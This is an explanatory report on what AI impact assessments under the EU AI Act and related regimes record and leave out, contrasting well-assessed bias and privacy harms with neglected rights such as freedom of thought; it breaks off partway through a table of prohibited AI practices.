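# Harms that AI impact assessments leave out, and why

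## What AI impact assessments record, and what counts as a blind spot

An AI impact assessment is a written examination, usually done in advance, of how an AI system may affect people, with the measures that the organisation behind it plans in response. Public bodies and companies that build or use AI write several kinds of these documents. Other groups compile lists of possible harms or collect reports of harm that has already happened. These records regularly cover bias and privacy. They less often mention freedom of thought, freedom of assembly, dignity and epistemic autonomy (a person's capacity to form and revise beliefs through their own reasoning and choice of sources), and sometimes only name them in a list. It is hard to tell which harms were overlooked, because a form is left blank both when its author considered a harm and dismissed it and when the author never thought of it.

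### The documents and their readers

The newest of these documents is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which *Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires some users of AI to complete. Under the Act, a provider develops a system or puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. For example, a firm that sells reading software is a provider, and a school that runs the software is a deployer. The deployer writes the FRIA before first use and assesses the system against the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers human dignity, freedom of thought, freedom of assembly and the right to education, as well as privacy and non-discrimination. The official reader is the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on a country's market.

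The FRIA builds on the older human rights impact assessment (HRIA), which organisations use to find out how a project harms the human rights of the people it affects, and to respond. Companies commission HRIAs, often for a single site, such as the 2014 assessment of the Bisha mine in Eritrea cited in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024). The company reads the result first, and investors, local communities and campaigners read it if the company publishes it. Mantelero warns that an HRIA for AI differs from the traditional kind, that few people have experience with one, and that designing a method to find the risks is still the "elephant in the room" of the AI Act.

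A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is narrower in practice. Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires one from any organisation that plans risky processing of personal data. The organisation writes it before the processing starts and mostly keeps it in-house; the data protection authority sees it on request, or when a high risk remains after the planned safeguards. Article 35 refers to people's "rights and freedoms" in general, so a DPIA could in principle cover much more than privacy, but the questions on the form are mostly about how data is handled. In the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* of DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, the DPIA part covers purpose, legal basis, children's data, minimisation, storage, accuracy, access, correction and erasure. "Risks to people" is one heading among these and takes up about two pages.

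Other records do not start from a particular use of a particular system:

- An incident database is a public collection of reported events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Volunteers and researchers compile it after the fact, largely from news reports, for other researchers and for policymakers. It is separate from the official channel for serious incidents, which, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes, opens for most high-risk systems in the EU on 2 December 2027.
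- A risk taxonomy is an ordered list of the kinds of harm that an organisation looks for. Researchers, standards bodies and companies write such lists before they have any one case in view, and the main readers are people who go on to write tests and assessments. A harm that is absent from the list will probably be absent from their work too.
- A model card is a short document that a provider publishes with a model, setting out its intended uses, test results and known limits. Deployers and other developers read it to decide what the model is fit for.
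- A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for severe risks from its most capable models. The developer writes it ahead of release and revises it, and regulators and outside researchers read it. In the EU, a code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for such a plan. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the plan must also set out who in the company holds responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking those risks.

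### What Article 27 requires

The FRIA is the only legally required assessment that covers the full range of Charter rights, but the requirement applies only to some deployers and uses. The uses are drawn from Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses in fields such as education, employment, policing and public benefits. For these uses, Article 27 requires a FRIA from public bodies and from private entities that provide public services, except where the system helps to run critical infrastructure. It also requires one from any deployer, public or private, that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that sifts job applications with AI therefore doesn't have to carry out a FRIA, although the Act treats that use as high-risk. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public doesn't have to either. Harms that arise mainly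 in deployments like these will look rare in a count of FRIAs, even if they are common.

The EU AI Act lists six things that the assessment must contain:

- (a) a description of the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with the purpose that the provider intended;
- (b) the period over which the deployer will use it, and how often;
- (c) the categories of people and groups that this use is likely to affect;
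- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed about the system;
- (e) the arrangements for human oversight, following the provider's instructions;
- (f) the steps to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a route for complaints.

None of the six items names a right. Only item (d) requires the deployer to identify harms, and the deployer must work out which rights are at stake, with help from a provider that may know the software well but hardly know the school or benefits office using it. The list doesn't oblige the deployer to explain why it left out a right or to ask the people affected. The preprint *Proposing PaFRIA* points out that recital 96 of the Act suggests involving stakeholders, but a recital guides interpretation and creates no duty of its own.

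The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider, so many deployers can repeat the omissions of one careless assessment. But a deployer that finds any of the six elements out of date must update it. Once the assessment is complete, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority and submits the filled-in template. Article 27 does not require deployers to publish the full text, though another part of the Act requires public authorities to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database.

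### The new date and the draft template

No deployer is under this duty yet. It was due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III systems, which stand alone rather than form part of a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device. The European Union gave as its reasons the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. (The later date of 2 August 2028 concerns AI inside regulated products, which Article 27 does not cover.)

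The Act will apply to systems that reach the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. On that wording, a state school could buy a reading test in 2027 and use it until the summer of 2030 without a FRIA, and a bank with an unchanged credit model might never need one. The new date is still ahead, so any FRIA in circulation today was done voluntarily, in a pilot or under some other rule. Organisations that assess rights voluntarily are unlikely to be typical of those the Act will require to do so.

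The Omnibus rewrote paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 27 and left the rest unchanged, including the six items. Under the old paragraph 4, a FRIA was to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same obligations. Now the deployer may refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them in, but only for obligations that the DPIA meets. This saves some retyping. However, a busy deployer could use answers about data storage and access in place of answers about education or assembly, and a reader who has the FRIA without the DPIA would find a cross-reference instead of the analysis.

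Paragraph 5 requires the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to produce a questionnaire template, which so far exists only as a draft. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office developed the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, published it on 16 November 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027. The draft follows the order of the six items, and the office has invited deployers to try it on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final. Until then, they can use unofficial models such as ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which splits the work into five phases and is aimed mainly at public authorities.

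### Four levels of visibility

"The assessment covers the right to education" can mean anything from a ticked box to a year of fieldwork, so it helps to separate four levels of visibility. A harm is *named* if it appears anywhere in the record. It is *considered* if the assessor asks whether and how it could arise in the specific case. It is *measured* if someone gathers evidence of how often it happens or how bad it is, and *acted on* if the organisation changes something because of it. The levels do not have to come in that order. A school can switch off a worrying feature without measuring anything, and that may well be sensible.

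In an invented example, a primary school buys an AI reading test. Each child reads a passage aloud, the software counts the misread words, and the teacher uses the result to put the child in a reading group. The school worries that the software mishears children with certain accents, so it checks for that, but it does not ask how the test affects a child's education. The table shows what each level would look like for these two harms.

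| Level | Accent bias | Effect on the child's education |
|---|---|---|
| Named | The record mentions discrimination | The record mentions the right to education |
| Considered | The school asks whether the software mishears some accents | The school asks what happens to a child after a low score |
| Measured | Someone compares error rates between accent groups | Someone follows the progress of children whom the test put in an easier group |
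| Acted on | A teacher listens again to doubtful recordings | Teachers review every placement each term, using other work as well |

The school fills in the whole middle column but at most the first row of the right-hand column. Fixing the accent problem would not prevent the second harm, which can happen to a child whose speech the software recognizes perfectly. For example, a nervous seven-year-old stumbles on the day and the software records every word accurately, but the child is put in the lower group, gets easier books for a year and falls behind.

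Some new tools grade harms, but a grade records a judgement, which is easy to mistake for a measurement. Until somebody supports the grade with evidence, the harm has only been considered. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free program from the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Commission method for EU-funded researchers that rates likelihood and severity on a four-level scale for each right, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. This is sound because without averaging, a mild result for privacy cannot cancel out a serious one for education. But users can rate the affected rights only after deciding which rights are affected, which is the step where the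 school went wrong.

### When an omission is a blind spot

In this report, a blind spot is a harm that an AI system could plausibly cause people, that its impact assessment does not record, and that no other check covers.

A route to harm is credible if someone can spell out its steps for the case at hand. For example, a low score puts a child in a lower group, where the child gets easier books and progresses more slowly. Proof that the harm has occurred is not required, since an advance assessment could hardly supply any, but a general worry that AI might be bad for education is not enough. A harm that is only named counts as omitted, because nobody has asked whether it arises. A harm that the author considered and wrongly dismissed does not count as omitted, because a reader can at least argue with the author's reasoning.

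The remaining condition is the easiest to get wrong, because another check may exist without covering the harm in question. The school's DPIA deals with the voice recordings. Its provider may follow a standard for managing AI risks. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, reports that one draft standard, prEN 18228, includes risks to fundamental rights and the needs of vulnerable people. But the provider relies on its own knowledge of the product and may never learn how this school sorts its pupils. The harm is a blind spot if nobody else is checking for it. If teachers already reassess every group each term, or a school inspector looks at how placements work, leaving the harm out of the FRIA does little damage.

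A harm may be missing from an assessment because it is irrelevant to the system, so its absence alone proves little. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an unofficial advice note for researchers, Mantelero (2026) observes that companion robots in education may suggest values to the children who talk with them, and lists freedom of thought among the rights at stake. A test that counts misread words has no obvious way to influence values like this, so its assessor can reasonably leave freedom of thought out. Totals also need to be read in light of which systems were assessed. If freedom of assembly appears in five of a hundred assessments, that is stronger evidence of a blind spot when ninety of them concern cameras in public squares than when ninety concern credit scoring.

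A harm may also be missing because another rule already bans the practice that causes it. The AI Act has prohibited systems that infer emotions in schools since February 2025, except for medical and safety uses, so an assessment of a lawful reading test need not consider the harms of inferring children's moods. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, which the European Union describes as a severe risk to dignity and personal autonomy. But a ban explains an omission only for the practices it covers. The ban on intimate images excludes cartoonish ones, and a humiliating cartoon of a colleague can still harm their dignity.

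A reader can tell whether the author overlooked a harm or decided to leave it out only if the assessment gives reasons, and most forms don't require them. The Spanish consumer federation CECU (2025) compared several FRIA models and found one, a draft led by the civil society group ECNL, that requires a documented justification for every choice of risk level and every mitigation measure. A reader of that form can see why the author graded a right as low-risk. When the reasons aren't recorded, the surest way to learn them is to ask the author, as the EU's rights agency did when it interviewed providers and deployers in five countries (FRA, 2025).

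## Bias and privacy, the harms that assessments do see

The school with the reading test looked into accent bias but overlooked the effect on a child's education. Many careful organisations would do the same, because an assessor checking for bias can borrow most of the method from others who have done it. For privacy, the assessor has a legal procedure to follow and often a colleague whose job is privacy. Comparing bias and privacy with other rights suggests what an assessor lacks when the harm is to freedom of thought or assembly.

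### What makes bias assessable

Hiring is the best-documented case. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. It was the first law anywhere to demand bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*. An auditor who works under it has several advantages:

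- The law names the groups. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. The categories come from a workforce report that larger US employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law.
- The outcome is countable. A candidate either advances or doesn't. If the tool produces scores, the auditor counts the candidates who score above the median.
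- There is a comparison group. The auditor divides each group's rate by the rate of the group that does best.
- Data exist. Employers keep records of past applicants, and the auditor may pool records from several employers or use test data if there are too few.
- Software does the sums. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites Aequitas, a tool that checks disparities between groups against set thresholds.
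- Claimants have a legal remedy. Local Law 144 gives job seekers no right to sue, but older discrimination laws still apply.

The usual example of that last point is *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*. *Pramana* (2026), a paper on verifying the claims of AI agents, says the case established that existing discrimination statutes apply to AI hiring tools. That claim is a little strong, because the company settled in 2023 and, as Wright and colleagues note, its software automatically screened out all older applicants, which is much cruder than a statistical gap between groups. Still, the case gives an employer's lawyers a concrete reason to worry about bias.

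### The four-fifths rule

The best-known test for hiring bias is the four-fifths rule from the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software shortlists 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.40, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. This is below 0.8, so an auditor who applies the rule flags the result. The software would have had to shortlist 48 women for the ratio to reach 0.8.

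The EEOC itself has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. Unlawful discrimination is possible at a ratio of 0.81 and not certain at 0.67. The ratio is even less reliable when few people apply. If the software picks three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is again 0.67, but picking one more woman would have closed the gap.

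Even a reliable ratio doesn't show whether the selection criteria are any good. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under the Civil Rights Act the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Software that shortlisted 50 men and 50 women by the first letter of their surnames could have a perfect ratio of 1.0 and be useless. Software with a ratio of 0.67 might be testing a skill the job requires, and US law lets an employer defend it on that ground.

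The ratio also doesn't show whether anyone should be ranked this way, because it only compares groups. A system that grades applicants on how often they smile in a video interview could treat men and women identically and still demean all of them.

The rule's official standing in the US has become doubtful this year. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on 9 June that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. In July OPM, the federal personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, and the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the workforce reports from which New York takes its categories. The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The proposal has gone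 to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would still be liable for neutral-looking practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group. Anyone could also still calculate the ratio between two groups' selection rates, such as 40 percent and 60 percent. But legislators and agencies created much of what makes bias easy to assess, and they can remove it.

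### Privacy has a procedure

Privacy is covered by a legal duty, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), though it has no equivalent of the impact ratio. The GDPR also requires almost every public body, and many companies, to appoint a data protection officer. The organisation must ask this officer for advice on the DPIA and may not dismiss the officer for doing the job. Organisations can also use standard forms, such as the Catalan template.

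When a school buys software, someone is already responsible for privacy and knows which form to fill in, but few schools would have made anyone responsible for freedom of thought.

This arrangement can also narrow what an assessor looks at. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, warns that cross-references to the DPIA could become "a shortcut that narrows FRIAs to data protection risks". That is plausible, because an organisation with one trained officer and one familiar form will be tempted to give that officer the new task, and the officer will start from that form.

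### Sensitive data for bias tests

Testing for bias can conflict with protecting privacy. An auditor can't compare selection rates by ethnicity without knowing the applicants' ethnicity, but the GDPR generally prohibits processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions and trade union membership.

The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed these data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The European Union justified the change by calling bias detection and correction a "substantial public interest", and gave the example of tools that score applications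 for permits and licences. A city that uses software to rank applicants for market stalls could therefore, if strictly necessary, process data on their ethnic origin to find out whether the software disadvantages one group.

The city would have to meet six conditions:

- (a) other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- (b) technical limits restrict reuse, with strong security and measures such as pseudonymisation;
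- (c) only authorised people have access, and the city documents that access;
- (d) no other party receives the data;
- (e) the city deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- (f) its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The EU's data protection bodies had asked in January that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reported. The final text keeps the strict necessity test. EDRi nevertheless counts the change among those that weaken or complicate safeguards. The concern is understandable, because more organisations may end up holding lists of who belongs to a minority in order to check that they treat minorities fairly. Article 4a also does not require the organisations it newly covers, including deployers, to test for bias.

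No other right seems to have an exception like this. Suppose the same city wanted to find out whether its cameras keep trade unionists away from demonstrations. It might need data on union membership, but Article 4a is about bias in AI systems, not about whether people stay at home. The city could survey people with their explicit consent, or look for another exception in the GDPR. It would have to work out for itself the legal basis, the question and the standard for judging the answer.

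Freedom of expression on online platforms probably comes closest to bias and privacy. The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms give reasons when they remove a post, and all but the smallest must let the user appeal, so removals can be counted, and the affected users know about them and have a remedy. Gaumond and Régis (2023), in *Assessing Impacts of AI on Human Rights*, report that the rate of wrongful removals doubled when YouTube replaced many human moderators with AI during the pandemic. But such figures leave out the posts that people hold back from writing.

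### Which harms are easy to imagine

Gaumond and Régis argue that people focus on bias and privacy because these problems are "relatively easy to imagine", while it is harder to picture how AI infringes other rights.

One of their examples is software that checks job applicants' social media for slurs, obscene language or racy images. Most people can see at once that it intrudes on private life, and would soon suspect that it might flag one ethnic group more than another. The effect on expression takes longer to trace. People hear that employers use such tools, so they delete old posts, stop "liking" things and perhaps avoid a protest where someone might photograph them. Some never apply to an employer that runs the software. A bias auditor who works from applicants' records would miss this, because the harm happens before anyone applies.

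The example is persuasive, but the argument rests on examples like it. Gaumond and Régis did not ask assessors which harms they had considered, and assessors may have become more aware of other rights since the two wrote. The direction of causation is also unclear. Gaumond and Régis expect the discrimination risk to become commonplace as people hear about it more often, which suggests that repetition is part of what makes a harm easy to imagine. Years of lawsuits, audits and news stories about biased software have given assessors many examples of that risk.

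If so, a better form could help assessors think of more harms. Gaumond and Régis criticise a US federal form that asks agencies to outline the risks they anticipate and offers only "privacy, civil rights, civil liberties" as examples. They prefer a Dutch framework that covers more than a hundred rights and sub-rights, including academic freedom and whistleblowing. Assessors will name more harms with a list that long, though they still have to work out how each could arise in the case at hand.

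### What New York's audits are worth

Organisations often assess bias badly, even though it may be easy to see. Five months after Local Law 144 took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, as job seekers would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only where the software's output is decisive, for example because it outweighs every other criterion. Employers judge for themselves whether it is. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might have run an audit without publishing the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful. Readers have the same problem when an impact assessment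 leaves out a right.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Just over half (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the earlier, smaller collection, 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because each audit reports many ratios, and a single low one is enough to count the audit in the 53%. Both collections probably make the software look fairer than it is, since an employer with bad numbers has good reason not to publish them.

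Some of the audits could hardly have detected bias. About one report in six used test data, and in at least one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores tend to give every group a similar result, whatever the real software does.

Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose the software shortlists 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.83, which passes. Another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women, the ratio could be as low as 0.69, with none of them shortlisted, or as high as 0.97, with all of them shortlisted. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds like these for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants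 are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

The city has done little to catch such weaknesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the responsible department.

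An employer can also comply fully with Local Law 144 without acting on the bias an audit finds, because the law sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't specify a response to a low one. The law leaves out age and disability, which other discrimination laws cover.

A sound calculation can still miss bias if the auditor makes it at the wrong point in the hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines Barcelona's public employment agency, where women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. If everyone else was a man, the impact ratio was about 0.93, well above the four-fifths threshold. The researchers followed candidates through each stage, from the choice of search keywords to the employer's final decision, and found five disparities that the overall figure hid. The ratio was 0.76 for shortlisting to full-time jobs and 0.79 for mid-salary jobs, both below the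 threshold.

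## Freedom of thought

Freedom of thought is the right not to have one's thoughts forced into the open, punished or impermissibly altered. An assessor checking for these harms has no measure comparable to the impact ratio and very little case law. The *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief* (Shaheed, 2021) quotes a description of the right as "the only human right without any real application". The report was the first attempt within the UN system to set out the right's content comprehensively, and it did not conclude that the right is unimportant.

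### Holding a belief and showing it

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, gives everyone "freedom of thought, conscience and religion". By 2024, 174 countries had ratified it, according to BYU's *ICCPR Article 18*, a university teaching outline. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights uses the same words. The text that matters for a FRIA is Article 10 of the EU Charter, which protects the freedom in the same way as Article 9, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026). An assessor can therefore use the Court's rulings on Article 9 to interpret Article 10.

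Both treaties separate holding a belief from manifesting it, for example through worship or teaching. A state may limit how people manifest a belief if the limit has a basis in law and is necessary for a purpose such as public safety or the rights of others. The state may never dictate what people believe or coerce them into changing their minds. Under the Covenant, this holds even in a public emergency. Lawyers call the inner, absolute part of this freedom the *forum internum* and the outer part the *forum externum*.

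The line between belief and conduct is less clear in practice. In a 1997 case, the Turkish air force had retired a military judge because his behaviour showed that he had "adopted unlawful fundamentalist opinions". The Strasbourg court accepted that the air force was responding to his conduct, which broke military discipline, and found that Article 9 did not protect him. A government that wants to punish a belief can often find some conduct to point to. Roberts (2019), in *Reconceptualising the Place of the Forum Internum and Forum Externum*, challenges the idea that the two are clearly separate.

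The European Court of Human Rights also protects only convictions that reach a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Pacifism and veganism have passed this test, but in 2021 some Czech parents' critical opinions about vaccination did not.

Few rulings concern thought rather than religion, and they are hard to interpret. Shaheed cites a 1997 decision about Finnish parents as a sign that choosing a child's name can count as thought. The European Court of Human Rights guide lists the same decision among those that refused protection under Article 9. Both readings can be right if the parents' preference was a thought and Article 9 did not cover acting on it, but few assessors without legal training would work that out.

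### The four elements in the UN report

Shaheed sets out four possible elements of the right, and the legal support for them is uneven.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, takes the view that people should not have to reveal their thoughts. The European Court of Human Rights has gone further on religion, holding that authorities may not force people to behave in ways from which others could infer their beliefs. In one case, a Polish pupil had opted out of religion classes and the school offered no ethics class instead, so the pupil's reports showed a dash in place of a mark. Nobody had asked what the pupil believed, but the court found a violation because the dash exposed the pupil to stigma. Software that draws conclusions from missing data could have the same effect.

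People should not be punished for their thoughts, which include beliefs, desires, fantasies and intentions they have not acted on. Shaheed reports wide agreement on this principle. He adds that companies as well as states may breach it, whether or not they identify the thoughts correctly.

The ban on impermissible alteration is harder to apply, because people influence each other's thoughts all the time. Shaheed distinguishes three kinds:

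- Coercion works through force or threats, including the threat of losing a job, schooling or medical care.
- Modification acts directly on the brain, for example through drugs given without consent.
- Manipulation controls a person's psychological processes, and is the most likely of the three to involve ordinary software.

Shaheed suggests telling manipulation from legitimate persuasion by looking at whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would notice the influence, and whether the influencer exploits an imbalance of power. He also lists harm, but commentators disagree about its role. Some think harm is what makes an influence manipulative, while others think it only makes manipulation worse. Under the second view, a hidden technique that got people to eat more vegetables could still breach the right to freedom of thought. The weight given to each factor can also vary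 from case to case. An assessor looking at content filters for children, for instance, might give most weight to the imbalance of power.

The last element is an environment that supports thinking, with access to information, a decent education and academic freedom. This element has the weakest support. Critics told Shaheed that a state with a duty to create the right conditions for thought could use that duty to justify propaganda. States already have many of the same duties under other rights, such as the right to education.

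### Privacy, expression and discrimination

Suppose an employer uses software to read staff messages and predict who would support a trade union. Reading the messages raises a privacy problem. It may also affect freedom of expression, because staff who know about the software will watch what they write. If the employer then passes over likely union supporters for promotion, that is probably also discrimination.

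Another objection, based on freedom of thought, is that the employer is trying to find out, and perhaps punish, a sympathy that nobody has acted on. This objection applies even if the employer stores the messages securely. It also doesn't depend on unequal treatment of groups. If the employer secretly manipulated all its staff into opposing unions, it would interfere with how they think even though it treated everyone alike. An assessor who files the right under discrimination on grounds of belief would miss that interference.

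Freedom of thought is hard to separate from freedom of expression, because people often work out what they think by talking or writing. Some scholars would therefore give expressions of thought the same absolute protection as thought itself. Shaheed warns that this could extend the right too far, since states may limit expression for good reasons. Freedom of opinion is even closer to freedom of thought, and one commentary he quotes treats thought as the process and opinion as its result.

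### Three cases near the boundary

**Political views inferred from browsing.** A political consultancy buys browsing records and uses software to guess each person's political views. Some scholars argue that people think partly with their notebooks and phones, and that a search history is therefore itself thought. Shaheed is cautious about this argument. If search histories had the absolute protection given to thought, a court could presumably never order a suspect to hand over theirs. Privacy law also already gives search histories some protection.

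The assessor doesn't have to settle that debate, because a political view is a thought wherever the evidence for it comes from. How the consultancy uses its guess matters more. A profile that nobody uses is mainly a privacy problem. Using it to send each person messages that play on their particular fears, while hiding why they are receiving them, starts to look like manipulation. Spain's Constitutional Court ruled that political microtargeting, which tailors messages to individuals or small groups using their data, threatened "ideological freedom", which scholars interpret as a mixture of freedom of thought and freedom of opinion.

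**Emotion recognition at work.** A call centre might use software that listens to its staff and reports who sounds resentful. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, whom Shaheed consulted, reserves "thought" for richer mental content and excludes emotions and preferences. Others count emotions as part of thinking because they incline a person towards one thought over another. The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because a manager will usually use signs of resentment to guess what an employee thinks of the job, which is a thought on either view.

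Such software also makes mistakes. Shaheed cites a 2018 study in which some emotion recognition tools wrongly judged Black faces to be angry twice as often as white ones. An assessor would probably identify this as bias, but a tool with equal error rates would still be guessing at what employees feel.

A hypothetical benefits office uses software to read messages from its 20,000 claimants. The software flags 2% of them (400 people) as not wanting to work, and the office cuts their payments. If the software is right about three-quarters of them, an assessor who looks only at accuracy would count 100 people harmed. On Shaheed's account, all 400 have a complaint, because the office punished each of them for a supposed desire. It could lawfully have asked about their conduct, such as whether they had applied for jobs.

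Shaheed's view is sensible, since it would be odd to protect people only when software infers their thoughts correctly. But a false record may not be enough to establish a violation if it has no consequences. In 2020, the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint of a Romanian prisoner who said that his file listed the wrong religion. The alleged error had not affected his ability to practise his religion, and only the prison authorities could see the file.

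### Absolute rights and risk scores

On a typical risk form, an organisation rates how severe and how likely a harm would be, lists safeguards that would reduce it, and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This works for privacy, because the law allows some intrusions if they are proportionate to a good enough purpose, but it works badly for freedom of thought, which is an absolute right. *Upgrading the protection of children from manipulative and addictive strategies* (2022), a paper on online games, points out that no competing interest can justify interfering with an absolute right. A game that interferes with a child's freedom of thought therefore violates that right even if its operator follows data protection rules.

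Suppose the benefits office has a manager review every flag, and the number of people who lose money falls from 400 to 40. On its risk form, the office would now rate this severe harm as rare instead of fairly common, and it might accept the remaining cases in return for the savings. But 40 people would still lose money because of what the office believes they want, and if the right is absolute, the savings cannot justify that.

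But somebody must first decide whether there is any interference, and this takes judgement. Shaheed himself says that whether persuasion has become coercion must be assessed case by case. His factors for manipulation, such as the imbalance of power, are matters of degree. Rulings by the European Court of Human Rights on revealing religion also depend on consequences. The court found that the dash on the Polish school report was a violation, but not the two dashes on a German tax card, which showed that the holder paid no church tax. Only the employer and the tax authorities would normally see the card.

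Those rulings support the reply less than they appear to. The European Court of Human Rights' guide treats the right not to reveal a religion as part of the freedom to manifest one, which states may limit. So the rulings don't show that the absolute core of the right to freedom of thought can be limited when the consequences are mild.

Assessors do have to judge severity, as the reply says, but that doesn't justify accepting a residual risk in exchange for a benefit. They can also make proper use of likelihood. A prison can estimate how likely its guards are to torture someone, and put cameras where the risk is highest, without treating any torture as acceptable. Similarly, assessors could be required to state first on the form whether the system would reveal, punish or improperly alter what people think, and to give reasons for their answer. If it would, the organisation would have to change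 the design or drop the system. If it only might, the organisation could use the scores to help decide which safeguards to put in place first.

A drawback of this approach is that the people filling in the form have a strong reason to answer "no" when a "yes" can stop the project. Shaheed observes that violations have been hard to imagine because the right is absolute and some see its scope as narrow. An assessor who thinks only brainwashing violates the right will seldom find a violation.

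### What Article 5 of the AI Act bans

The EU bans some uses of AI instead of scoring their risk. García Majado (2025) explains in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* that the Act adjusts its rules to the level of risk, and that Article 5 covers practices that nobody can use without endangering fundamental rights or EU values. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) include freedom of thought among the rights that the bans aim to uphold. The recital behind the bans, as the Commission summarises it, lists privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and children's rights, but not freedom of thought.

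Five of the bans bear on it most directly.

| Banned practice | Conditions | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; it aims to distort behaviour or does so; it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Lawful persuasion is outside the ban |
| Exploiting vulnerability | The system exploits age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the same tests for behaviour and harm | None listed, but the harm must be significant |
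| Emotion recognition | The system infers emotions at work or in education from biometric data | Medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | The system uses biometric data to infer political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership or certain other traits | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets |
| Crime prediction | The system predicts that a person will offend, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime |

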